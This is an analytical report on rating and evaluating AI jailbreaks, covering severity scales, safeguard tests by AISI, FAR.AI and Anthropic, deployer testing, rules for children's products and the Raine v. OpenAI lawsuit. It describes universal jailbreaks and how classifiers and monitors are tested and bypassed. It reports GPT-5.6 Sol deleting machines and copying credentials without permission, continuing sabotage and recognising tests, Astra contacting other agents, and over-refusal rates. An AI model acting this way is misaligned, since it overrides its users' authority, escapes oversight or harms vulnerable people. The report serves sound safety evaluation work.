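The table applies the criteria to the Fable 5 bypass and to an imagined universal jailbreak that its finder has reported confidentially.

| Criterion | Reported Fable 5 bypass | Imagined universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None on the tested code, by Anthropic's comparison; unknown on harder code | High, if it makes even experts much faster |
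| Breadth | Several flaws, but one kind of task | Most of the prohibited tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Fairly low, since the researchers needed several manual steps | High, if it works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | High, since the press has described it | Low, as long as it stays confidential |

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the reported bypass scores CJS-0 and the other three rows don't matter. If the government is right that the bypass opened dangerous capabilities, it could score considerably higher, particularly now that so many people know about it. The scale doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the way to settle it is to give Fable 5 and the weaker models the same difficult code and compare what they find.

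The universal jailbreak would score high on three criteria and low on the fourth. The low score could rise in a day if someone published the technique, which is a good reason to fix the vulnerability while the technique is still secret.

The Frontier Model Forum has published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, with four similar criteria. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes Version 1.0, which is open for comment until 21 December. The framework scores each criterion from 0 to 3, and capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the others. The Forum advises against relying on the framework until revisions are complete.

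A ceiling based on capability gain can keep a jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly from being rated as highly as a more dangerous one. Suppose a confidential jailbreak scores 3 for gain, 3 for breadth, 3 for ease and 0 for discoverability. A famous trick might score 1, 2, 3 and 3. Both total 9, although the first is plainly more dangerous. In Anthropic's draft, only a gain of exactly zero limits the rating, so the draft could overrate well-known tricks of little use.

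CNAS proposes that the government assess jailbreaks by different criteria. These are how many subjects a jailbreak works for, how dangerous the answers are, how many people could obtain the jailbreak, and whether it keeps working through a long task as well as a single exchange. The last is a useful addition because a hacker may need a model's help over hundreds of steps. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it against other companies' models before deciding what to do.

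The main objection to Anthropic's scheme is that developers would be scoring failures of their own products, and independent testing would deal with that. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agrees that the reported bypass was minor, though it admits its knowledge is limited, but doubts that Anthropic should write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that rates its own worst episode as informational. That doesn't make the criteria wrong, and a government that wants to recall a model also needs some way to show that the danger is new.

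### How the scores differ from CVSS

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate software vulnerabilities. CVSS gives each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10, based on how hard it is to exploit and how much damage it does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 3.1, which is still in wide use, combines the three kinds of damage as follows:

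impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Each letter stands for one kind of damage and has the value 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. If all three are 0, the impact and the whole score are both 0, however easy the attack is.

A jailbreak of a chatbot with no access to anyone's data scores 0 under this rule. That seems right if the jailbreak only makes the chatbot swear. But a universal jailbreak that helps a criminal attack a power grid also scores 0, because the developer's service loses no data and keeps running. The criminal still has to break into the grid through some other flaw, which would get its own CVSS score.

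An attack therefore scores zero on CVSS if it did no damage to a system, and zero on CJS if the attacker gained nothing new. The Fable 5 bypass probably scores zero on both. The universal jailbreak scores zero on CVSS and close to the maximum on CJS, so a company that ranks all its security work by CVSS could leave its most dangerous jailbreak at the bottom of the list.

A jailbreak's score can also fall as other tools improve, even when the CVSS score of the flaw it finds stays the same. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. Its CVSS base score is still 10, as it was in 2021, because a server that still has the flaw is just as exposed. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's score can change. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been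 severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak score is therefore only meaningful with a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared.

### Who has to find and repair such a jailbreak

The duty to test falls mainly on the developer. A company that builds a product on Fable 5 can't retrain the model's classifier, and an auditor it hires can do little with a universal jailbreak except report it to Anthropic. But a deployer with access to a version with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5, has to make sure that people without permission can't use the model through its product. Security audits ordinarily cover this kind of access control.

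Anthropic keeps jailbreaks and software vulnerabilities in separate programmes, but it treats the most severe jailbreaks as companies usually treat serious vulnerabilities. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that obtains detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The programme gives participants free access to a model to test, and sends reports of ordinary flaws such as SQL injection elsewhere. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of that model. It is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night, and says it will start deploying a first remedy for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

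Techzine reports that OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-5.6 models to the public after the Fable 5 order and chose to release them in stages. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has "High" and "Critical" levels that cover cybersecurity. Suppose OpenAI gave the public a version of a very capable model that refuses advanced cyber requests, and kept the full capabilities for a small group of testers. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a jailbreak that defeated the public version's safeguards would bypass a decision about who may use those capabilities.

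The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also links safeguards to release. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models should have safeguards robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaking, taking into account how they release the model. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an example safety framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on this chapter, but cautions that the example may not fully meet the code.

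### If attackers can use an open-weight model instead

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its learned parameters, so anyone can run it on their own computers, without a classifier or account check, and retrain it to stop refusing. If such a model can do what Fable 5 refuses to do, Fable 5's safeguards inconvenience honest users without hindering attackers. Moussouris makes this objection, and it is strong in the case of Amazon's report, because Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, found the same flaws.

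The objection depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. According to the open letter to Lutnick, quoted in The Record, the leading Chinese ones are "only months behind the best American models". A few months can matter a lot in security. Anthropic planned for selected companies to use its Mythos models to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. The longer the safeguards on the public version hold, the more flaws those companies can repair.

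The letter also warned against taking the best capabilities away from defenders. That loss is serious only if the best models can do things that open-weight ones can't, and in that case attackers would want those models too. The signatories are right that a restriction can do more harm than good, but they can't consistently treat the gap in capability as important for defenders and negligible for attackers.

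An attacker can also turn to another company's closed model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that one method of searching for universal jailbreaks found hundreds on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the case for strict safeguards on capabilities that all four models share, but not the case for safeguards on capabilities that only the strongest model has, because an attacker who switches to a weaker model loses them.

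Capability gain already accounts for the objection. If an open-weight model can do the same thing, the gain from a jailbreak is zero, and the developer has little reason to keep blocking the behaviour. Anthropic accepts this for flaws that many widely available models can find, and says it is then better to let Fable 5 find and fix them. Safeguards of this kind are therefore temporary, and a developer should review them whenever a stronger open-weight model appears. Otherwise its model will keep refusing defenders' requests after attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model.

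A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't rely on safeguards to make the release safe, because anyone can remove them. It has to decide whether to release the model based on what the model can do without them. A deployer that uses such a model may still want to know whether customers can jailbreak its product, but a jailbreak there gives the public nothing it couldn't already get by downloading the model.

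## What evaluations of the model itself measure

A developer that relies on safeguards to release a capable model has to test how well they work. It usually publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The same card normally reports tests of the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives its users. Anyone who claims that jailbreaks belong only to alignment evaluation is treating these two sets of tests as one.

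There is some reason to group jailbreaks with alignment failures. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests much as they train it to be honest, so a jailbreak shows that the training failed in some situation. But many safeguards are separate from the model's behavior. For example, a classifier can successfully block an answer that the model would have given, even though the model's training failed.

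### Prohibited help and unwanted conduct

In a safeguard evaluation, the adversary is a user who wants prohibited help, and the model fails by giving it. An alignment evaluation examines what the model does of its own accord, and the model often fails by doing something its user did not want.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an alignment failure inside the company. An employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a remote server. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed copies of code. It later acknowledged that some work might be lost. In another case, it copied stored login credentials to a different machine without permission. Because that action was unauthorised, it had a security impact even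 though nobody attacked anything.

A model can do well on one kind of evaluation and badly on the other. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol both ways, and OpenAI summarises the results. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of safeguard testing, often within hours. In the alignment tests, it gave the model AI safety research tasks and looked for sabotage, meaning deliberately poor work that would undermine the research, but confirmed no cases. When AISI started the model partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time.

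OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released in September with a more capable model, reports the opposite result. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks that bypassed OpenAI's policies without making the model much less capable, and none found one that met the criteria. (OpenAI's own searches did find some, which it says it has mitigated.) In one alignment test, however, the model could come across a message board used by what appeared to be other AI agents. Astra tried to communicate with them in 27% of the runs in which it found the board. OpenAI classes this as unintended engagement.

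Astra's failure was only partial, because it never took the unauthorised action the testers were watching for, while GPT-5.6 Sol took it in 52% of such runs. But nobody had jailbroken Astra, and no test of its refusals would have revealed the failure.

The two kinds of failure also need different fixes. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons would not have stopped the model from deleting the virtual machines, and better judgement about which machines to delete would not stop a user with a jailbreak. OpenAI runs separate monitors for Astra, one for users who seek prohibited help with biology or hacking and one for signs that the model is exceeding its user's instructions.

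Alignment and safeguard evaluations have different weaknesses. A model may behave better in an alignment evaluation because it recognises the test. GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of this in 3.2% of AISI's main sabotage tests and 9% of the tests that began partway through, and AISI advised caution about the results partly for that reason. The main weakness of a safeguard evaluation is that it may miss a jailbreak that a harder search would find.

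### How testers build a safeguard evaluation

Testers first need a list of prohibited behaviours. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers at Anthropic with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at AISI, explains why evaluators look for universal jailbreaks. A harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs a method that keeps working. He contrasts this with a model that says something toxic once. The results of such evaluations would therefore not include a chatbot that swears, or one that helps with fraud if fraud were not on the list of harms tested.

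Testers also have to specify the attacker's skill, access and budget. OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that checks answers, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged, none of which real attackers would have. FAR.AI measured cost instead. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports finding no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

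AISI's testers broke the same model's safeguards within hours. The two findings are compatible, because AISI had inside information and FAR.AI may have used different methods. But deployers who read only one finding would get very different impressions of the model depending on which one they read, so a safeguard result means little without a description of the attacker.

Graders then have to decide whether an answer would really help. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each question, listing the points a useful answer would contain, and count how many of those points each answer covered. They treated an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards.

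This is a better test than checking whether the model refused, because some jailbreaks make a model much less capable. Without a jailbreak, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions. Under two attacks that disguised the request and the answer, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who used the first of these would often get a wrong answer.

Other jailbreaks barely reduce a model's capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, when tested with the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found, compared with 83.6% without it.

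The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a vendor's study of 15 models, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. For eight of the models, the two success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. OpenAI uses a stricter measure for conversations with Astra, under which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's n attempts.

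The choice of attacks matters just as much. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of a fixed set of attacks seeking help with severe biological harm, while Astra refused 98.2%. However, OpenAI had used attacker models to write these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, and it ran the test without the classifiers that protect its products. The 10.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attack on the finished product would fail.

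Finally, testers have to count the harmless requests that the system refuses, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect safeguard score. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, measured both kinds of refusal. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Those refusals would probably bother a laboratory that asks hundreds of such questions a week, though a student may not mind rephrasing one.

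### One classifier study in detail

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's prompts and another to check the model's answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written statement of what was permitted and harmful. Attackers later found that they could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to the second classifier, which checked answers without the question.

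Cunningham and colleagues replaced this pair with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It took more compute to run, so they added a first check that needs little compute. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it writes. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of real traffic, to a separate classifier that examines them more closely.

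The researchers had people try to break four versions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to the first version | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
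| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and easy to believe. The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker, because it rests on testers finding only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If the final version were as easy to break as the first, they would find about 3.7 on average in that many attempts, and if the finds were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests, which makes their results harder to compare.

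The other results are more encouraging. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. "No universal jailbreak found" therefore describes how far a particular group of people got, and a better-equipped group may get further. All the researchers work at Anthropic, which sells the model that the classifiers protect, so tests by outsiders are particularly valuable.

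The refusal rate in the bottom row comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes correct refusals as well as mistakes, so at most one request in 2,000 was mistakenly refused. That is very low, but it is an average over all requests, most of which presumably had nothing to do with chemistry or biology. The researchers also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the comparison classifiers did. A company building a tool for chemists should expect a higher rate.

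### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public record of outside tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 advanced systems. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested.

Its best-known result compares biological misuse tests of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier model. Experts needed more than seven hours to break the later one and had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

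Developers can therefore make a jailbreak take about 40 times as much expert time. However, that figure comes from comparing two models that AISI doesn't name, and other models improved much less. AISI also cautions that it measured whether a model complied, not whether the information was accurate or usable by a novice.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards also varies with the subject. Davies gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. According to AISI, the times differ because developers put most effort into biology and some classifiers cover only one kind of misuse. A developer can therefore truthfully report that experts needed hours to break its biological safeguards, even if its other safeguards hold for only a few minutes. Davies also says open-weight models are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

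More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks in a public contest, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

Later tests also covered cybersecurity. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks AISI reported and worked to block each one. AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

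Six or seven hours is long enough to deter a merely curious person, but it is less than a working day for an expert employed by a criminal group. Safeguards that delay such a group have to be combined with ways to detect the attempt. OpenAI, for instance, also reviews the accounts of users who repeatedly ask for dangerous help and may close them. An evaluation that counts only the hours until the first success doesn't measure whether the attacker would have kept the account that long.

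### Why results may not carry over to a product

These results apply to the model in the setup that was tested. A product built on the model may differ from that setup in several ways, so its deployer may not be able to reuse the results.

The product may lack the classifiers, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this can matter. Under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with blocking switched off and 10.0% with the safeguards on. After OpenAI used that result to improve the safeguards, the model solved none under the same attack, though AISI found other attacks. A deployer that used the same model without these safeguards could be relying on protection that its product doesn't have.

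Classifiers may also be present but not cover the harms that concern the deployer. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to decide whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Only conversations that it flags go to the slower model that can block an answer. This system does little for a deployer worried mainly about users getting advice on self-harm or tax fraud. Protection against those harms depends mostly on the model's own refusals and whatever safeguards the deployer adds.

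Two products built on Astra could also have different protection because monitoring depends on how each connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply its monitor for misaligned behaviour to Astra in the Chat Completions interface, on the grounds that the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In another interface, the monitor can't automatically pause a conversation if the deployer sends each request separately without a lasting record.

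A different system prompt can change the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could be more prone to exceed its instructions when the system prompt emphasised persistence. A deployer might easily write such a prompt, for example by telling a coding assistant to keep going until every test passes. OpenAI gives no figure for the effect, so a deployer who uses a prompt like this has to measure it.

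Fine-tuning, in which a deployer trains the model further on its own examples, can weaken the safeguards. AISI warns that access to fine-tuning may introduce weaknesses that are difficult to mitigate, though its report includes no measurement of this. Some classifiers read a model's internal numbers, and OpenAI trains these separately for each model because the patterns in the numbers differ. If fine-tuning changes the patterns enough, a classifier made for the original model may work less well.

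AISI describes a similar gap that can arise when the attacker and the model converse in a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The main model may then give a harmful answer that the monitor can't recognise. AISI gives no figure for this effect either, so a company that serves customers in Welsh can't tell from an English test how much less protection it has in Welsh.

Finally, a model may change while its name stays the same. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, its coding product, Codex, still used the July versions. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month, but a deployer who knows only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" can't tell which evaluation results apply.

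Evaluation results may not carry over even between settings of the same model. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but does more computing in parallel for each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* generally treats results for one as good evidence about the other, but OpenAI tested Pro separately in some cases because the setting could materially change the risks.

These differences can also help the deployer. OpenAI's basic jailbreak scores leave out its production classifiers, so a product that has them should resist jailbreaks better than the model did in the tests. A deployer can restrict the product further, for instance by having it answer only from a fixed set of approved texts.

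### What a deployer can reuse and what it has to test

Deployers can most readily reuse evidence of what the model could help an attacker do if every safeguard failed. This is a property of the model itself, and a deployer is unlikely to measure it better than the developer or a government institute. Other results apply to a deployment only under certain conditions.

| Evidence | Can the deployer reuse it? |
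|---|---|
| What dangerous help the model could give without safeguards | Yes, for the same version, unless fine-tuning or new tools add abilities |
| How hard universal jailbreaks are to find on the tested subjects | Yes, if the product has the same version, classifiers and kind of access |
| Whether the model tends to exceed its instructions | Only as a warning about what to test, because the system prompt and tools affect it |
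| Whether users can get past the deployer's own rules | No, because nobody else has tested those rules |
| How many of its users' harmless requests the product refuses | No, because its users ask different questions |
| How the product behaves in a language the tests left out | No |

A deployer's first job is to confirm that its product uses the same model and safeguards that the developer tested. It can ask the developer which version it receives, which classifiers run on its interface, what subjects they cover, and whether fine-tuning affects them. It doesn't have to repeat 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's weapons safeguards, because it would probably learn little and most companies have no one qualified to judge the answers.

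The deployer can then focus on tests that only it can do. A bank whose assistant may discuss accounts but not recommend shares should try to get share recommendations out of it, in every language the bank supports. The bank should also collect harmless requests from real customers and count how many the assistant refuses.

By the same arithmetic as for repeated jailbreak attempts, a bank that tries 300 typical requests and sees no refusals can be about 95% confident that its refusal rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, it would need about 6,000 requests with no refusals. For most products, the smaller test is enough to find a problem that customers would notice.

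The bank should keep these requests and its attempted jailbreaks as a fixed set, and run them again whenever it edits the system prompt or the developer updates the model. Because the developer may update the model without changing its name, the bank should also run the set on a regular schedule. The fixed set can show that an old jailbreak has started working again, but someone still has to look for new ones from time to time.

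## Products for children: the user is the person to be protected

A bank that tests its assistant is mostly protecting itself and its other customers from the user. A company that makes a chatbot for children also has to protect the user, even from answers the child deliberately seeks. Security audits don't normally test whether a product protects users from their own choices. For example, if an adult turns off the spam filter on their own email account and then falls for a scam, the tester has no breach to report.

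Adults usually decide how to use their own accounts, but in a product for children, a parent or school decides. A child who gets past a restriction overrides someone with more authority, much as an employee does by opening a salary database without permission. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, but this is no defense for the company when the restriction exists to protect that user.

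The remedies differ too. A company can close a fraudster's account and consider the problem solved, but a distressed 13-year-old whose account is closed may open another with a false date of birth and have fewer protections than before.

### Three ways a restriction can fail

Suppose a storytelling app has a children's version and an adult version, and only the adult version tells gruesome horror stories. A child could end up with such a story in three ways:

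1. The child enters a false year of birth and gets the adult version.
2. The child uses the children's version and persuades the model to drop the restriction.
3. The child asks for a ghost story, then a slightly scarier one, and after two hours the model tells a gruesome one.

A child who enters a false year of birth to use the adult version of a product bypasses an access control, because the company has restricted who may use that version. A tester would report this even in a product with no AI, and the company's engineers can fix the age check without changing the model.

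Persuading the model to break a content rule is a jailbreak. The CVE definition leaves open whether such a rule belongs to a company's security policy, but the case that it does is clearer for a children's app than for a shop chatbot's rule against swearing, because the company has told parents what their children can't get from the app, and parents rely on that when they let their children use it.

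The failure in long conversations involves no attack, so it is hard to call it a vulnerability, and a tester who only tries attacks will miss it. It may still be the most worrying of these failures, because it can happen to a child who follows every rule. Finding it requires testing ordinary use in conversations as long as children's real ones.

When a model refuses a child's question, the child will often ask again in different words, as children do with adults. A company that counts every rephrased question as an attack could blame its users for most of its product's failures.

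### What the rules require

Rules in force in 2026 differ in how much resistance to circumvention they require. The table compares the UK Department for Education's product safety standards (*Generative AI*, updated on 19 January 2026), California's companion chatbot law (*CA SB243*), and the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 as the department summarises it.

| Rule | Where it applies | Standard it sets | Does it address deliberate circumvention? |
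|---|---|---|---|
| School standards | AI products for schools and colleges in England | "Robust protection" against jailbreaking | Yes, by name, but as guidance |
| SB 243 | Chatbots that people use for company | "Reasonable measures" against sexual content for known minors | Not expressly |
| Online Safety Act | Services where users share content or search live websites | "Highly effective" age checks for the most harmful content | Through the age check; the summary doesn't mention jailbreaks |

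The department lists its jailbreaking requirement under "Security", alongside passwords, permission levels and bug fixes. The January 2025 version of *Generative AI* contained the same line. The British government already treats resistance to jailbreaks as a security requirement for school products.

The department deals with long conversations separately, under "Filtering". It expects filters to work throughout a conversation, in several languages and despite common misspellings. It also expects time limits that a pupil can't bypass. When a pupil reaches the limit, the product should end the session and stay locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Ordinary software can enforce that limit however persuasive the pupil is.

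*Generative AI* gives no threshold for "robust". The word can't sensibly mean unbreakable, because AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The right attacker to imagine here is a pupil, who has far less skill than AISI's experts but has plenty of time and classmates who can try too. Thirty pupils who try ten times each make 300 attempts, as many as the scripted attack on the refund assistant, and a pupil who succeeds will probably tell the others.

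A school can respond to pupils' jailbreak attempts in ways the operator of a public chatbot can't. The department expects products to log prompts and responses and to alert staff when a pupil tries to reach prohibited material, so a teacher may hear about failed attempts before one works. The department also reminds schools that reprogramming a product could be an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, so a pupil the product is supposed to protect could, in principle, also be an offender.

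The standards also answer the objection that an application's maker can't fix somebody else's model. The department accepts that some standards depend on companies further up the supply chain, but it makes the supplier that works with the school responsible for assuring that those companies meet them. A supplier that can't get that assurance presumably needs a different model.

SB 243 is less demanding about circumvention. For a user that the operator "knows is a minor", the operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the minor to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A safeguard that fails at the first mild attempt may not be reasonable, but the law sets no standard for how much effort a safeguard must withstand.

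The word "knows" matters at least as much, because a child who claims to be an adult may lose these protections, and an operator that never learns its users' ages may owe them less than one that does. One important duty doesn't depend on age. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that operators must maintain procedures to prevent content about suicidal ideation or self-harm and to direct users to crisis helplines.

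The California Legislature also required annual reports starting in July 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these will include the number of crisis referrals. That number is easy to collect but is weak evidence of whether the safeguards work, because a chatbot could refer a user to a helpline many times and still give harmful answers in between.

The Online Safety Act puts more weight on the age check. Services it covers must use highly effective age assurance to keep children from pornography and from content that encourages or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A check that any child can pass by entering a false birth year seems unlikely to qualify. For illegal content, the Act requires proportionate steps. But it covers generative AI services only if they have certain features, such as letting users share content with each other, so a simple chatbot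 may fall outside these duties.

### Who is responsible in Raine v. OpenAI

None of these rules settles who is responsible when a minor comes to harm after getting past a safeguard, and a California court may have to decide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and gave him harmful information. The allegations remain unproven.

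The family mainly claims that OpenAI removed a safeguard, not that their son defeated one. According to the complaint, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content about self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI replaced them with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, the model was to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content, although it still instructed the model not to encourage or enable self-harm.

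The family also raises circumvention. EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* reports their allegation that ChatGPT neither ended the session nor started any emergency protocol that simple workarounds couldn't bypass. The two claims are compatible, since either a missing safeguard or a weak one could be a design defect.

The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory recorded his age. If so, a better age check would have added little, because the product already had his age and failed to act on it. The same facts would make it hard to decide, under SB 243, whether an operator "knows" a user's age when only its software has recorded it.

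OpenAI denies responsibility. In a filing of 25 November 2025, quoted by Futurism, it attributes the harm at least partly to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI says that users under 18 need a parent's consent and that it prohibits using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's published terms also forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations".

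OpenAI's lawyers say the model pointed Adam to support more than 100 times and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*).

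The argument from the terms of use is a weak defence of the product's safety. A rule against bypassing safeguards doesn't strengthen them, just as a bank doesn't pass a security audit because its terms forbid customers to steal. According to the complaint, California law treats a product as defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and this test covers uses the maker could have foreseen as well as those it intended. OpenAI wrote a clause against bypassing its safeguards, so it evidently foresaw that some users would try. It could also have foreseen that a teenager in distress wouldn't consult the terms.

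OpenAI has a better argument if its account of the conversations is right. No model can recognise every hidden intention, and a company that foresees that users will try to get around its safeguards may still have no reasonable way to stop a particular attempt. The family's lawyers reply that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in a first exchange.

The transcripts could show which account is more accurate. OpenAI gave them to the court under seal, saying the complaint quoted them selectively. In a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the family has chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

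San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the case among the consolidated ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12. Two of the eight cases described in the original motion concern minors. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts a dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product, because OpenAI calls it a "software based service" and product liability law traditionally doesn't cover services.

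On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits by families in the same court, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes another suit that joins the coordinated claims, and notes that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from its consumer app in February. The court has not yet decided who was responsible in the Raine case.

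### Measuring long conversations

The complaint cites a test that shows how much a model's result can depend on the length of the conversation. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but 73.5% in dialogues with several exchanges. The family's lawyers took both figures from the system card that OpenAI published in August 2025 for GPT-5, a later model.

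A score of 73.5% means the model failed in roughly one dialogue in four. If each dialogue had the same independent chance of failure, a user who had five dialogues would see at least one failure about 79% of the time. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the longer test may also have contained harder requests. But OpenAI wrote in an August 2025 post, quoted in the complaint, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

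OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. This is the right kind of test for failures that occur without an attack, and testing against a list of known jailbreaks can't replace it.

The 73.5% doesn't come from accounts registered to minors, so it doesn't measure how well a child's account works. The complaint has thinner evidence on that, citing a Washington Post reporter who got past ChatGPT's new parental controls within minutes. That shows a way around the controls existed, but not how many teenagers would find it.

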